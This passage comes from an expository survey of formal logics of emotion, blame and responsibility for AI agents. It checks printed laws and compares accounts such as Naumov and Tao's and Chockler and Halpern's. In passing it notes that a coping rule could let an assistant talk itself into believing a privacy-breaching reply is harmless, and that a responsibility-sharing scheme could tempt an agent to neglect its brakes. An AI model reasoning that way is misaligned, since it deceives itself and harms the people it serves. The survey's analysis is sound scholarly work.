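- If it does not believe it can, it may weaken its belief that the plan will fail (wishful thinking), or come to mind the failure less (mental disengagement).

Dastani and Lorini mean this as a model of how people cope. It would be risky as a design for machines, because the second case applies whenever the robot *doesn't believe* it has control, which includes being unsure. If the assistant fears that its reply to the manager will reveal the illness, and is not sure whether a safer reply exists, then under these rules it may persuade itself that the reply is harmless.

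The rule for coping with social anger concerns only intentions. An agent may adopt the intention to do $b$ if it knows that the harm will be false after $b$:

$$\mathrm{Trg}(i,b^+) := \mathrm{SAnger}^l_{i,j,r}(a,\varphi,\psi) \wedge \mathrm{K}_i\,[(i,b)]\,\neg\mathrm{Harm}^n_{j,r}(a,\psi)$$

The responses to anger that Dastani and colleagues have in mind are returning the container to R1 or banning R2 from the harbour. But harm requires accountability, which ends with the next action, as anger does in the logic of Adam and colleagues. Switching on a lamp therefore counts as a successful response, just as returning the container does. Dastani and colleagues prove that a successful response removes the anger, but every other response removes it too. They want to extend accountability to earlier actions, which Dastani (2025), in *Formal Models of Emotion*, still lists as future work.

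Brännström and Nieves (2026), in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, object more generally that logics of emotion do not constrain how mental states may change. They describe a person's emotion by variables that include accountability and control potential, and add a rule called "forbids to cause", which lets a designer list changes in a user's emotions that a system must never cause. Their rules concern the user's mind, but a similar rule for the agent's own mind could rule out wishful thinking.

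### Checking the printed laws

Dastani and colleagues list a number of laws that they say follow from the definitions. Four of them describe how accountability for a complex statement depends on accountability for its parts. The definition of accountability is short enough to check them by hand, and two are false as printed:

| Printed law | What follows from the definition |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Account}(\neg\varphi) \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{Account}(\varphi)$ | Only left to right |
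| $\mathrm{Account}(\varphi \vee \psi) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{Account}(\varphi) \vee \mathrm{Account}(\psi)$ | Only left to right |
| $\mathrm{Account}(\varphi \wedge \psi) \rightarrow \mathrm{Account}(\varphi) \vee \mathrm{Account}(\psi)$ | The whole law |
| $\mathrm{Account}(\varphi) \wedge \mathrm{Account}(\psi) \rightarrow \mathrm{Account}(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ | The whole law |

The law for "not" fails when $\varphi$ is true both before and after the action. Suppose a lamp is on the whole time R2 is taking the container. R2 did not turn it on, so R2 is not accountable for the lamp being on. By the printed law, R2 is then accountable for the lamp being off, although it is on. Anyone who added this law to the logic as an axiom would make it inconsistent:

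1. $\neg\mathrm{Account}_j(a,\top)$ (a logical truth was never false before the action)
2. $\mathrm{Account}_j(a,\neg\top)$ (from line 1 by the printed law)
3. $\neg\top$ (accountability for a statement implies that the statement is true)

The law for "or" fails when one of the two statements was already true. R2 is accountable for the container being gone, so by the law it is accountable for the container being gone or the lamp being on. But the lamp was on before R2 did anything, so the "or" statement was already true.

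Two more laws need a smaller repair because they refer to beliefs of *exactly* a given strength. One implies that R1 is angry at R2 only if its belief that R2 is accountable for obstructing it is exactly as strong as its blame. In the worked example, R1 blames R2 with strength 6 but believes that R2 is accountable with strength 9, since its only doubt about that is whether its own gripper was broken. The law would wrongly imply that R1 is not angry. Replacing "exactly" with "at least" fixes both laws.

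Another law, which is only vacuously true, states that an agent who is socially angry on its own behalf, with the same goal in both places, is also plainly angry. No agent can be socially angry in this way, because it would have to believe both that the goal is still possible for it and that the goal is not.

These errors do not affect the definitions, but they show that writing a theory in symbols does not make its author's claims about it true. Dastani's 2025 lecture slides still contain both false laws for accountability, although they correct a different law. The law titled "no blame for unavoidable" now concerns the outcome that $j$ could not avoid, whereas the 2017 version concerned its negation. Because the definitions are explicit, anyone can find such errors in a few lines, without guessing what "accountable" means. A computer could also have found them, since the logic is decidable.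 A vague statement such as "people are accountable for what they bring about" would have been much harder to refute.

### Blame without norms, knowledge or omissions

Dastani and colleagues define blame "without any negative connotations", as a belief about what someone caused and could have avoided. It does not imply that they did anything wrong. If the harbour manager had assigned the container to R2, R1 would blame R2 just as much for taking it, and could be just as angry. Under the rules of Steunebrink and colleagues, the chess player who loses her queen to a legal capture could likewise be angry at her opponent. Adding a clause that $i$ believes $a$ broke a norm would exclude these cases, but the language would first need a way to express norms.

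An agent can also be blamed without having known about or intended the outcome. R2, for example, might not have known that R1 wanted the container. *Responsibility and blame* excuses agents who had no reason to expect the outcome, and *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) distinguishes causing an outcome from knowing about it and from intending it. R1 might want to ask R2 for the container back in all these cases, so this simpler definition of blame may be enough for coordinating robots. But it is too crude for deciding whom to punish, or for predicting whether the employee will forgive an assistant that disclosed her illness by mistake.

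Under this definition, agents also cannot be blamed for failing to act. Suppose R2 sees the container sliding towards the edge of the quay and could easily stop it, but does nothing. R2 has not acted, so it is not accountable for the loss. Many social norms require people to do something, such as answer a question, return what they borrowed or warn someone of danger, and an agent could break all of these without being blamed. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) avoids this problem by defining a group as blameworthy for any true statement that it had a strategy to prevent.

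## Blame defined by the power to prevent an outcome

Philosophers have long debated the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao turn this principle into a definition. They take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. Their models are games in which all agents choose an action at the same time. A *play* is one way the game can go, and consists of everyone's actions and an outcome. Group $C$ is blameable for $\varphi$, written $\mathrm{B}_C\,\varphi$, in a play that meets two conditions:

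1. $\varphi$ is true in the play.
2. The members of $C$ had some combination of actions such that $\varphi$ is false in every play in which they take those actions.

The main example is a real case from California in 2018. A four-year-old boy got hold of a gun and accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin. Police arrested the girl's grandfather for having the gun and for endangering a child. In the model, the grandfather can hide the gun, in which case the girl lives, or leave it out, in which case she may live or die. If she dies, he is blameable because hiding the gun would have guaranteed that she lived. He is blameable even though he did nothing that made her death certain, so the definition covers omissions.

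### The axioms

Naumov and Tao prove that a short list of axioms yields every general truth about blame in these games. In words, the main ones are:

- Nobody is blameable for something that did not happen.
- The group with no members is never blameable.
- If a group is blameable for something, so is every larger group that contains it.
- If a group is blameable for $\varphi$ in one play, it is blameable for $\varphi$ in every play where $\varphi$ is true.
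- Suppose $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ in every play. A group that is blameable for $\psi$ is then also blameable for $\varphi$, provided $\varphi$ is true.
- Suppose two groups have no members in common, and there are plays in which one is blameable for $\varphi$ and plays in which the other is blameable for $\psi$. The two groups together are then blameable for "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" whenever it is true.

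The fourth axiom, called Fairness, is harsh because it makes blame depend on what happened and on what the group could have done, but not on what it actually did. If the grandfather had put the gun on a high shelf and the boy had climbed up to it, the grandfather would be just as blameable as if he had left it on the kitchen table.

### Blame for disclosing, but not for "disclosing or withholding"

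In the office case, let $d$ mean that the assistant discloses the illness. If it discloses the illness, it is blameable for $d$, because it could have withheld the information. It is not blameable for "$d$ or not $d$", which is true whatever it does. Blame therefore does not extend to logical consequences. This is an advantage over the $\mathrm{Idl}$ operator, under which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it.

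The same feature leads to a sensible result in the assistant's dilemma. Suppose again that disclosure violates the employee's standards ($V_e$) and withholding violates the manager's ($V_m$). An assistant that discloses is blameable for $V_e$ but not for "$V_e$ or $V_m$". The employee can blame it for breaking her confidence, but nobody can blame it for the fact that someone was wronged. The last axiom requires the two groups to have no members in common because otherwise the assistant, which is blameable for $d$ in some plays and for "not $d$" in others, would be blameable for "$d$ or not $d$".

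Blame does carry over in the other direction, from weaker statements to stronger ones. If the assistant is blameable for the manager knowing about the illness, and it is raining, the assistant is also blameable for the combined fact that the manager knows and it is raining. It therefore picks up blame for coincidences, just as the thief was ashamed about a coat and a backfiring lorry.

A more serious difficulty comes from the phrase "whatever anyone else did". Suppose the employee's sister could have phoned the manager with the news but didn't, and the assistant told the manager. Under this definition, the assistant is blameable for telling the manager but not for the manager's knowing, because the sister could still have phoned if the assistant had stayed silent. Only the assistant and the sister together are blameable for the manager's knowing. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's operator, which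 holds other people's actual choices fixed, gives the more natural answer that the assistant could have prevented it.

### Knowing how to prevent it

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) uses a traffic accident as its motivating example. A car and a truck with failed brakes are approaching a crossroads. The car's driver sees the truck's flashing lights and realises that either slowing down or accelerating would prevent a collision, but she does not know which because she does not know the truck's speed. She slows down, and they collide. Accelerating would have prevented the collision, so she is blameable under the original definition, although a court would probably not hold her responsible.

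The revised definition requires a single action that would have prevented the outcome in every starting situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the real one. The agent must therefore know that such an action exists and which one it is. Under this definition, the human driver is no longer blameable, but a self-driving car would be if it had received the truck's exact speed by radio. The agent does not have to know that the outcome occurred, so a murderer who never learns that the victim died is still blameable.

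However, a person can know how to prevent something without expecting it. If the game starts an hour earlier, the driver can also choose to stay at home. That would have kept her out of a collision in every situation she considered possible, so the definition makes her blameable for the crash. The same is true of nearly anyone who has an accident after choosing to go out. Whether the definition excuses her therefore depends on when the modeller has the game start.

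*An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2020) also restricts blame to the smallest groups that knew how to prevent the outcome, so unrelated strangers no longer share it. It calls an agent "responsible" but not "blameable" if the agent had a strategy to prevent the outcome but did not know it.

Groups can know things that none of their members know. In another traffic example, a car and a truck can avoid a pile-up only by manoeuvring together, and each needs to know the speed of a vehicle that only the other can see. The pair is blameable if it fails to pool this information by radio. But blame under this definition depends on whether the pooled information would have been enough, not on whether the members could or should have pooled it. Suppose the assistant knows in confidence that the employee's illness is infectious, and a personnel officer knows in confidence which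 colleague is especially vulnerable. If together they could have kept the two apart, the pair is blameable when the colleague falls ill, even though a norm required each of them to keep their secret.

### What prevention would have cost

People do not usually blame someone for an outcome that would have required a great sacrifice to prevent. In *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, Cao and Naumov ask whether one has to climb onto a roof to save a kitten. They give every action a cost, with at least one free action for each agent, and write $\mathrm{B}^s_C\,\varphi$ when $\varphi$ is true and $C$ is a smallest group that could have prevented it at a total cost of at most $s$.

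In their example, a fire starts after Alice takes an action that costs her 5 and Bob takes a free one. Alice could have prevented the fire on her own at a cost of 100. Bob could not have prevented it on his own. Together they could have prevented it if Alice had done what she did and Bob had taken an action that cost 3, for a total of $5 + 3 = 8$. Who is blameable depends on how much sacrifice morality may demand:

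| Limit on sacrifice | Blameable for the fire |
|---|---|
| 8 | Alice and Bob as a pair |
| 50 | Alice and Bob as a pair |
| 100 | Alice alone |

The last row is a side effect of looking for the smallest group. Once the limit reaches 100, Alice could have prevented the fire alone, so Bob escapes blame. Bob is not blameable on his own at any limit, even though, given what Alice actually did, he needed to spend only 3 to prevent the fire.

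Cao and Naumov count the whole cost of prevention, not just the extra cost beyond what was already spent. They admit this is wrong for a company that spent \$100,000 on an imperfect safety device when \$100,001 would have bought one that worked. If the company had spent the \$100,000 on a warehouse instead, they think the whole cost would be the better measure. A group's total cost also doesn't show how the cost is divided. A million people might be able to prevent something for about two million dollars, but it matters whether each pays two dollars or one person pays a million of it.

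An engineer could use costs to represent competing norms. If keeping the illness private means being less than candid with the manager, that could count as a cost of withholding the information. The assistant would then be blameable for disclosing it only if the limit was at least as high as that cost. The logic could then weigh one norm against another, which the logics of guilt could not do, but someone would have to assign the costs.

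### Knowing how someone else could have prevented it

In 1969 a student at Berkeley killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his therapist that he intended to. The therapist informed the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff's family. Her parents sued the university, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to use reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, which may include a warning.

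*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2020) models the case with two possible starting situations, one where the danger peaks in October and one where it peaks in November. The parents can keep their daughter safe by taking her on holiday in the right month, but only the university knows which month that is. The formula $\mathrm{B}^D_C\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true and $C$ knew how $D$ could have prevented it. The university is therefore blameable for the death, while the parents are not, because they did not know how to prevent it.

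The formula applies to far too many people. If $D$ is a killer, every bystander satisfies it as $C$, because everyone knows that the killer could have prevented the death by not attacking. Even the empty group satisfies it in the model, so Naumov and Tao's axioms for this operator leave out the rule that the empty group is never blameable. The formula also doesn't require $C$ to have any means of reaching $D$. A better formula would require that $D$ did not know what to do and that $C$ could have told $D$.

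The court's ruling also overrode confidentiality. Suppose the employee's illness is infectious and her colleagues could have stayed away from her if warned. The assistant is blameable under this formula if it says nothing and one of them catches the illness, but if it warns them, it is blameable for breaking her confidence. A specification would need something like Cao and Naumov's costs to determine whether protecting her colleagues or keeping her confidence matters more.

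### Seeing to it

A rival tradition uses STIT logic and treats responsibility as *seeing to it* that something happens, or guaranteeing it. Ming Xu axiomatised a version for single agents in 1998, and Jan Broersen and colleagues extended it to groups in 2009. The grandfather's earlier conviction barred him from owning a gun. Under this definition, he is responsible for breaking the law by possessing one, but not for his granddaughter's death.

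The two accounts can give opposite answers. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes American states where a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If both refuse, each has guaranteed the execution, but neither could have prevented it alone. The paper also uses an example of Halpern's in which fish die only if two factories both pollute a river. If both do, either factory could have prevented the deaths alone, but neither guaranteed them.

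| Case | Who saw to it alone? | Who could have prevented it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather leaves gun out, girl dies | Nobody | The grandfather |
| Both factories pollute, fish die | Neither | Both |
| Board and governor both refuse clemency | Both | Neither |
| Assistant and sister both tell the manager | Both | Neither |

The last row suggests that norms forbidding an action, such as revealing a secret, fit the idea of seeing to it, whereas norms requiring an action fit the power to prevent.

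*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, by Aldo Iván Ramírez Abarca, combines the two ideas. It has an active form of responsibility for contributions and a passive form for omissions, and divides each into three categories. With $[\alpha]\varphi$ for "$\alpha$ sees to it that $\varphi$" and $\Diamond$ for "it was possible that", the active forms are:

- *Causal:* $[\alpha]\varphi \wedge \Diamond[\alpha]\neg\varphi$. The agent saw to it that $\varphi$ and could have seen to it that not $\varphi$.
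- *Informational:* $\mathrm{K}_\alpha[\alpha]\varphi \wedge \Diamond\mathrm{K}_\alpha[\alpha]\neg\varphi$. It did so knowingly, and could knowingly have prevented $\varphi$.
- *Motivational:* the informational condition, and the agent also intended to see to it that $\varphi$.

The passive causal form, $\varphi \wedge \Diamond[\alpha]\neg\varphi$, is in effect Naumov and Tao's definition for a single agent. If the assistant puts "clinic, 3 p.m." in a calendar that the manager will certainly read, and could have kept the manager from finding out, it is causally responsible for the manager learning of the illness. It is informationally responsible if it knew that the manager would read the entry and knew how to prevent the discovery, and motivationally responsible if it also intended to inform the manager. But the active forms all require the power to prevent the outcome as well, so the clemency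 board and the governor are not responsible in any of these senses, even though each guaranteed the execution.

Abarca adds obligations separately to determine whether responsibility brings blame or praise. An agent *objectively* ought to do what all its best actions have in common, and *subjectively* ought to do what all its best actions have in common given what it can tell about its situation. Blame is highest for failing to do something that was obligatory in both senses. It is lower for failing a merely subjective obligation, and lower still for failing one that the agent had no way of recognising, which is close to how a fair-minded person might judge an honest mistake.

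Each possible course of history has a single number for how good it is, and the obligations come from these numbers, so the employee and the manager cannot have separate standards. If disclosing and withholding lead to equally good histories, the assistant is not obliged to do either and is not to blame for either choice. In the logic of Turrini and colleagues, it would be guilty either way.

### Degrees of blame in causal models

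Apart from Abarca's levels, the definitions so far are all or nothing, but work that starts from causation gives degrees of responsibility. In a causal model, equations describe how each variable depends on others, and one tests a cause by changing its value and recalculating the rest. *Responsibility and blame*, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, defines the degree of responsibility of a cause as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote by 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is $1/6$. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is already decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1.

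When the assistant and the sister both tell the manager, either would be decisive if the other had stayed silent. Only one change is needed, so each has degree $1/2$. This seems better than blaming neither.

The degree of *blame* is the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame $1/10$. If the assistant thought it equally likely that the sister would ring or stay silent, its degree of blame is the average of $1/2$ and 1, or $3/4$.

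Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, compares the agent's action $a$ with each alternative $a'$:

$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

Here $\delta$ is how much more likely $a$ made the outcome than $a'$ would have, or zero if $a$ made it no more likely. The function $c$ gives the cost of each action, and $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives $a'$.

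Suppose the manager is certain to know if the assistant discloses, but there is still a 0.3 chance that the sister will ring if it withholds. Then $\delta = 1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. If withholding costs 2 more than disclosing and $N$ is 10, the degree of blameworthiness is $0.7 \times 8/10 = 0.56$. But whoever applies the formula chooses $N$. With $N = 2.5$ the result is 0.14, and with $N = 100$ it is 0.69. Anyone auditing an agent by this measure would have to fix $N$ in advance.

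Individual degrees of blame can also add up to too little. If each of many fishermen justifiably believes that the others will overfish, his own restraint would make almost no difference, so each is hardly blameable when the stocks collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting". Treated as a single agent, the fishermen have a degree of blame close to 1, but the paper leaves open how to divide this blame among them.

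*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the causal and strategic accounts by converting a causal model into a game. It proves that a group's choice of actions is a cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. This condition is the main difference from Naumov and Tao. If the model prescribes that the sister stays silent, the assistant alone causes the manager to know. The theorem uses a later definition of causation than Chockler and Halpern's, under which only the assistant and the sister together are a cause when both tell the manager.

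### When nobody is responsible, or too many people are

An outcome for which no individual is responsible is a *responsibility gap*. (Philosophers also use the term for harm done by machines that are not moral agents.) Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate it with the rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President must give the order, and two officers must then turn their keys simultaneously. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped the launch. If the country is under attack and the President gives no order, nobody is responsible for the lack of a response, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

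A yes-or-no procedure whose participants see all earlier moves provably has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*. In such a procedure, however the decision goes, at some point one agent could have guaranteed either a yes or a no. A dean who can either decide a question or pass it to a committee is a dictator in this sense, and is responsible for whatever the committee decides.

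*Diffusion* is the opposite problem, in which several agents are responsible and can each point to the others. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, each could have made the bill law. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when agents act in turn and see all earlier moves, only elected dictatorships avoid diffusion. With two agents, one of them has to be a dictator from the start. For yes-or-no decisions, a short argument shows why:

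1. In such a game, if one agent cannot force a yes, the other can force a no, and the same holds with yes and no exchanged.
2. Suppose neither agent is a dictator, and $A$, say, cannot force a yes. Then $B$ can force a no.
3. $B$ is not a dictator, so $B$ cannot force a yes. Then $A$ can also force a no.
4. Whenever the outcome is a yes, both could have prevented it, so both are responsible.

Human oversight of AI systems can have two faults, since it can spread responsibility across several agents or leave nobody responsible. Suppose a personnel officer has to approve any message in which the assistant mentions someone's health. If such a message goes out, the assistant and the officer are both responsible. If the assistant never drafts one, nobody is responsible for the manager's ignorance, because the assistant could not have guaranteed approval. Making only one of them responsible for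 a message would mean letting that one decide alone. An organisation may reasonably prefer to keep the second check and accept shared responsibility.

If only bad outcomes matter, it is sometimes possible to avoid both gaps, where nobody is responsible, and diffusion, where several agents are. Jiang and Naumov consider procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and ask who is responsible when the result is unacceptable. In one example, a salsa team is disqualified unless a man and a woman appear in the same colour. If Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses first, both men can match her, so both are responsible. If Ann chooses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible. Changing the order does not always help, because the clemency procedure has a gap whether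 the board or the governor goes first. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking large procedures for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard in general.

When nobody is responsible for an outcome, someone may still be responsible for that gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories that act in turn, either of which can kill the fish by polluting. The first pollutes, and the fish die. The first factory could not have guaranteed their survival, because the second might have polluted anyway, so it is not responsible for the deaths. Neither is the second, because it could no longer save the fish. But if the first had refrained, the second would have been responsible for any deaths. The first is therefore *second-order* responsible, meaning it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the deaths. With $n$ agents who each act once in turn,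 someone is always responsible at some order up to $n$.

This restores the employee's grounds for complaint. If the assistant tells the manager first and the sister could have done so later, neither is responsible in the ordinary sense, but the assistant is second-order responsible. It is strange, though, to fault the assistant for depriving the employee of someone to blame, when she would say that it betrayed her confidence.

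Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility when actions may fail. Two self-driving cars approach an icy junction, and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The probability of a crash is therefore:

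| Who brakes | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only the second car | 0.6 |
| Only the first car | 0.2 |
| Both | $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ |

They use the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total in game theory. It averages how much each car's failure to brake adds to the risk, first when the other car brakes and then when it does not:

$$\text{First car: } \tfrac12(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.2) = 0.64$$

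$$\text{Second car: } \tfrac12(0.2 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.6) = 0.24$$

The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is risk that nobody could have removed. The first car has the larger share because its braking would have been more effective. If its chance of failing to stop had also been 0.6, its share would have fallen to 0.32. Mu and Najib want agents to weigh their share of responsibility against their other rewards, but this would give an agent a reason to neglect its brakes if it could.

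### Blame without wrongdoing

The philosophical principle makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility, but Naumov and Tao's definition makes it sufficient, so an agent is blameable for any true statement it could have prevented from being true. An assistant that keeps the employee's secret is "blameable" for keeping it, because the assistant could have disclosed the secret. Naumov and Tao suggest calling an agent praiseworthy when the outcome is good, but nothing in the formulas distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones.

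Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise the same problem. In their example, Bob could have shot Tom but does nothing, and Tom lives, so Bob's degree of blameworthiness for Tom's survival is 1. Calling this praiseworthiness would be just as odd, so for praise they compare an action with what is standard or expected. That comparison relies on people's expectations of each other, which are a large part of social norms.

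Even when an outcome is bad, defining blame by the power to prevent it can blame the wrong person. Jiang and Naumov describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light, as a law-abiding driver should, and was hit from behind by a lorry that could not have stopped in time. By their definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision and the lorry driver is not. The table of outcomes contains no rule about yellow lights or keeping a safe distance.

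Each of these accounts takes its norms from outside or leaves them out:

| Account | Where right and wrong come in |
|---|---|
| Naumov and Tao | Nowhere |
| *Responsibility and blame* | Nowhere, by design |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | The modeller may use the beliefs an agent *should* have had |
| Jiang and Naumov | A given formula lists the acceptable combinations of actions |
| Mu and Najib | They assume that the outcome is undesirable |
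| *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* | A given number ranks each course of history |

One remedy is to apply the blame operator to violations rather than outcomes. Let $v$ mean that the lorry was following too closely. If the model includes the lorry driver's earlier choice of distance, he is blameable for $v$ and the uncle is not. Likewise, $\mathrm{B}_a\,V_e$ means that the employee's standards were violated and that the assistant could have prevented this. The formula is false if the assistant keeps her secret, and true if it discloses the secret when nobody else could have done so. To cover the case where the sister might have rung, $V_e$ must mean that the assistant told the manager, not that the manager knows. Which reading is right depends on what the employee was entitled to expect when she confided in the assistant, and nobody can work that out from a list of available actions.

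## What a computer can check about these definitions

Many of the definitions of emotion and blame have consequences that their authors did not intend, such as the habitual thief who feels no shame. A computer could help to find them, but "verified" can mean four different things for an agent built on such definitions:

- *Consistency:* the definitions and norms can all be true together.
- *Entailment:* a property follows from them, for example that nobody is both proud and ashamed of the same result.
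- *Model checking:* a description of one particular agent satisfies a property, for example that the assistant never reveals a confidence.
- *Conformance:* the program that actually runs behaves as the description does.

Most work on the emotion and blame logics has checked consistency and entailment, with proofs done by hand. A few programs do model checking on small cases, but little work has addressed conformance.

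The most useful consistency check is on an organisation's own list of norms, before anyone builds an agent to follow them, because norms can introduce a contradiction, as the assistant's duties of candour and confidentiality did under the $\mathrm{Idl}$ operator. Definitions that only abbreviate longer formulas, like those of the twenty OCC emotions, carry no such risk.

### Decidability, and what it costs

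Checking consistency and checking entailment both mean testing whether a formula can be true in some model. A specification entails a property exactly when the specification and the negation of the property cannot be true together. If the logic is decidable, a program can always complete this test, though it may take a very long time.

Dastani and colleagues prove that their logic of anger is decidable by rewriting every formula until it contains no action operators. Suppose the event $\alpha$ flips the fact $p$ and leaves another fact $q$ alone. The rewriting rules include these:

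$$[\alpha]p \leftrightarrow \neg p \qquad [\alpha]q \leftrightarrow q \qquad [\alpha]\neg\varphi \leftrightarrow \neg[\alpha]\varphi \qquad [\alpha]\mathrm{K}_i\varphi \leftrightarrow \mathrm{K}_i[\alpha]\varphi$$

Each step moves the operator further inside the formula, until it reaches a basic fact and disappears. The remaining formula is about knowledge, plausibility and desire at a single moment, and decision procedures for such formulas already existed.

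A program could use these rules to refute the paper's false law about accountability and negation. If an action $a$ does not change $q$, then after rewriting, $\mathrm{Account}(a,q)$ requires $q \wedge \neg q$ and $\mathrm{Account}(a,\neg q)$ requires $\neg q \wedge q$. Both are therefore false, but the law requires exactly one of them to be true.

The rule for knowledge implies that an agent knows $\varphi$ after an event only if it already knew that the event would make $\varphi$ true. Disclosing the illness doesn't change whether the employee is ill, so in this logic the manager cannot learn of the illness by being told. A modeller has to treat "the manager knows" as a basic fact that the disclosure makes true, unconnected to the logic's knowledge operator.

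Deciding formulas in this logic is also PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Every known method for the hardest of those problems can take exponentially long. Dastani and colleagues give no upper limit, so deciding formulas in this logic could be even harder.

Beliefs do not by themselves make a logic of obligation undecidable. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add probabilistic beliefs to a STIT logic and report that the result is both complete and decidable. The main results for the logics of emotion and blame are these:

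| Subject of the logic | Result | Meaning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Complete, decidable, PSPACE-hard | A program can settle any formula, but perhaps very slowly |
| Regret and rejoicing | Decidable in a restricted language | Full STIT with groups has no such guarantee |
| Obligation based on belief | Complete and decidable | A program can settle any formula |
| Blame as the power to prevent | Complete axioms | Every general truth about blame has a proof |
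| Responsibility gaps and diffusion | Hard to detect in general | Checking a large decision procedure may be impractical |

None of these results shows that a definition is right. A complete logic of blame proves every consequence of its definition, including the unwelcome ones.

### Sixty children and an untidy room

Model checking needs a description of a particular situation, and possible-worlds models quickly become too large to write down. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a card game in which four players each hold five cards from a set of fifty. Listing every possible deal would take about $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ worlds.

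They avoid the list by giving each agent a *belief base*, a set of sentences that it explicitly believes. The agent considers a world possible if all these sentences are true there. Desires also come from the belief base. If Bob believes that crepes would be a reward, he finds worlds with crepes attractive, and if he believes that being tired is bad, he finds worlds where he is tired repulsive. The program takes an initial state, a vocabulary of sentences that each agent might believe, and a formula. It translates the formula into one about true-or-false variables and checks the translated formula without building the worlds one by one.

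The test case is a group of children who each find it tiring to tidy up alone. The program checks whether every child prefers having help to tidying alone, on a model with four possible beliefs per child:

| Children | States in the model | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{18}$ | 0.07 |
| 20 | $2^{360}$ | 0.57 |
| 60 | $2^{1080}$ | 5.67 |

The problem is PSPACE-complete, so some formulas will probably take far longer. But these times, on an ordinary laptop, show that checking can be practical even with a huge number of states. The formula differs slightly from its description because it compares tidying alone with *not tidying alone*, which includes not tidying at all.

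The program covers only the static part of the logic. The full language can also express adding a sentence to one agent's beliefs or removing one. De Lima and colleagues apply this by hand to an example about a child, Bob, who does not want to tidy his room. His mother can threaten to ban television, promise him crepes, or assure him that the work won't necessarily tire him. De Lima and colleagues conclude that any two of these remarks will make Bob prefer to tidy up.

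As printed, the formula is true for the wrong reason. The model contains only states in which Bob's beliefs belong to his vocabulary, which consists of the beliefs he starts with. He therefore doesn't believe the threat or the promise in any state. Any two remarks include at least one of these, so no state results from them, and every statement is vacuously true "after" them, including that Bob still prefers the mess. Adding the threat and the promise to his vocabulary makes the conclusion hold for the intended reason. A correct model checker would answer "true" in both cases, so a modeller should also check that the actions in a formula can happen.

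### Planning a user's emotions

Brännström and Nieves use answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts, rules and constraints, and a solver looks for every combination that satisfies them. Their model describes an emotion by four variables: how important the situation is (3 possible values), how attainable the person's goal is (3), who is accountable (4), and how much control the person has (3). This gives 108 emotional states, 16 of which have names such as "fear" and "pride".

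The solver takes a starting emotion, a target emotion and a set of rules forbidding certain changes. It then looks for a six-step plan that leads from the first emotion to the second, or establishes that none exists. Brännström and Nieves tried all 256 pairs of named emotions under each of two sets of rules. The "hedonic" rules are meant to promote positive emotions, and the "utilitarian" rules allow unpleasant emotions that may be useful later. The 512 runs took an average of 0.012 seconds each, and none took more than 0.046. This speed is good evidence that small cases are tractable, but the data were synthetic, so the runs provide no evidence about what real users would feel.

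Under the hedonic rules, every starting emotion leads to both joy and guilt, and none leads to anger. Guilt is included because the model represents it as a state of high importance and high attainability, and the rules count any state as positive if its attainability is at least as high as its importance. A system that obeyed these rules could therefore make its users feel guilty and count that as cheering them up.

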